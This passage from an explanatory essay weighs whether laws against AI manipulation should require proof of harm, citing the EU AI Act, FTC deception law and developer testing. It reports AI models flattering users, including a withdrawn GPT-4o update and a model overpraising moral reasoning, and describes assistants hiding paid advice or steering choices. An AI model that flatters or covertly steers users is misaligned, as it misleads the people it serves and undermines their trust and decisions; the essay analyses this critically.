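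Unlike the assistants in the three cases, an assistant that followed this constitution would not let the buyer think that paid advice was impartial, or call the writer's weak story excellent. It could frighten the smoker with the true risks of smoking but not with exaggerated ones, even if only an exaggeration would make her quit.

Having such a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI already had a rule against flattery in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released after the constitution, still often overpraised users' moral reasoning in the test described earlier. Users generally can't enforce these documents, and the companies can rewrite them. Publishing a rule may still have legal consequences in the United States. If a company tells the public that its assistant doesn't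 flatter users while knowing that it often does, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive.

### The case for requiring harm

Requiring proof of harm protects ordinary persuasion, such as charities showing pictures of hungry children or advertisers showing happy families. Recital 29 of the AI Act says that common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Without a harm requirement, the line between legal and illegal influence would depend entirely on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers disagree about. If a company risked a fine of 7% of its turnover whenever someone thought its assistant was too persuasive, it might make the assistant refuse to give opinions. The European Commission says that authorities should interpret the Act's bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

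Harm also gives a court something definite to examine. Bank statements and medical records can show what a person lost, but no comparable document shows whether an assistant respected someone's judgement. Two AI models that judged the same conversations for deception, as described earlier, mostly flagged different ones. A company could fairly object to a heavy fine that depended on who judged its assistant's conversations.

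### The case against requiring harm

Critics reply that a rule requiring proof of harm misses effects that are small, spread over many people or impossible to trace. Detecting a small effect can take a trial with thousands of people, and few regulators could run one for each new version of an assistant. People affected by a system can complain to an authority under the AI Act, but a buyer who doesn't realize that an assistant steered her choice won't know to complain.

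Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that a chatbot used for therapy could reinforce someone's low mood over months or years through conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook accepts that the Act covers harms that accumulate, but doubts that it will prevent this one. The Commission's guidelines partly address this concern by stating that psychological harm can build up unnoticed and that authorities should consider cumulative effects. An authority would still have to link the decline to the chatbot, which would be hard if the person had also lost a job or a partner in the same period. Krook adds that telling users they are talking to an AI system is not enough, because such labels may deepen their trust.

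The other complaint is that if the law requires proof of harm, somebody has to suffer before anyone can act. This is a good objection to a rule that requires actual damage, but a weaker one to Article 5, which also covers harm that is reasonably likely. Under Article 5, an authority can act before anyone is hurt if it can predict the damage. It often can't do this for a new system, because nobody has yet studied the system's effects on people over several years.

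### Proving what the company did

Many rules that don't require proof of harm don't require proof of manipulation either, though both sides tend to argue as if one or the other were necessary. These rules forbid a specific act, such as hiding a payment. A court can establish that act from contracts and from the instructions the company gave its model. Such a rule would cover the steered buyer without requiring anyone to define manipulation or measure her autonomy, and it would not restrict honest advertising.

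Flattery is harder to regulate in this way, because people disagree about how much praise a story deserves. Here too, much of the useful evidence is about the company. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), written by three former US consumer protection officials, lists questions that investigators could ask a developer. These include what it knew about the risks of flattery before releasing a model, whether it tested if more flattering versions kept more users, and what it found. A company that chose the more flattering version after seeing the results could hardly claim the flattery was accidental. The law could also require developers to publish how often their assistants flatter users, as suggested earlier.

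What someone should have to prove also depends on what they are asking for. A user who wants compensation for a loss should have to show the loss. A fine of 7% of turnover is severe enough to justify requiring proof of serious harm, or at least of a strong likelihood of it. An order to disclose payments costs an honest company very little, so proof that the company hid them is a reasonable requirement on its own. People on every side of the dispute about harm could accept this arrangement. A supporter of the comparative account can value disclosure because it prevents losses to other buyers, and someone who cares about autonomy can value it for the buyer's own sake.

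Rules that apply whether or not anyone is harmed do leave people like the frightened smoker worse off. A strict honesty rule would have forbidden the exaggeration that made her quit, and if nothing milder would have worked, she would still be smoking. But legislators have to consider everyone who asks an assistant about a health risk, including people whom the same exaggeration would harm. There is also little evidence so far that false figures work better than true ones.
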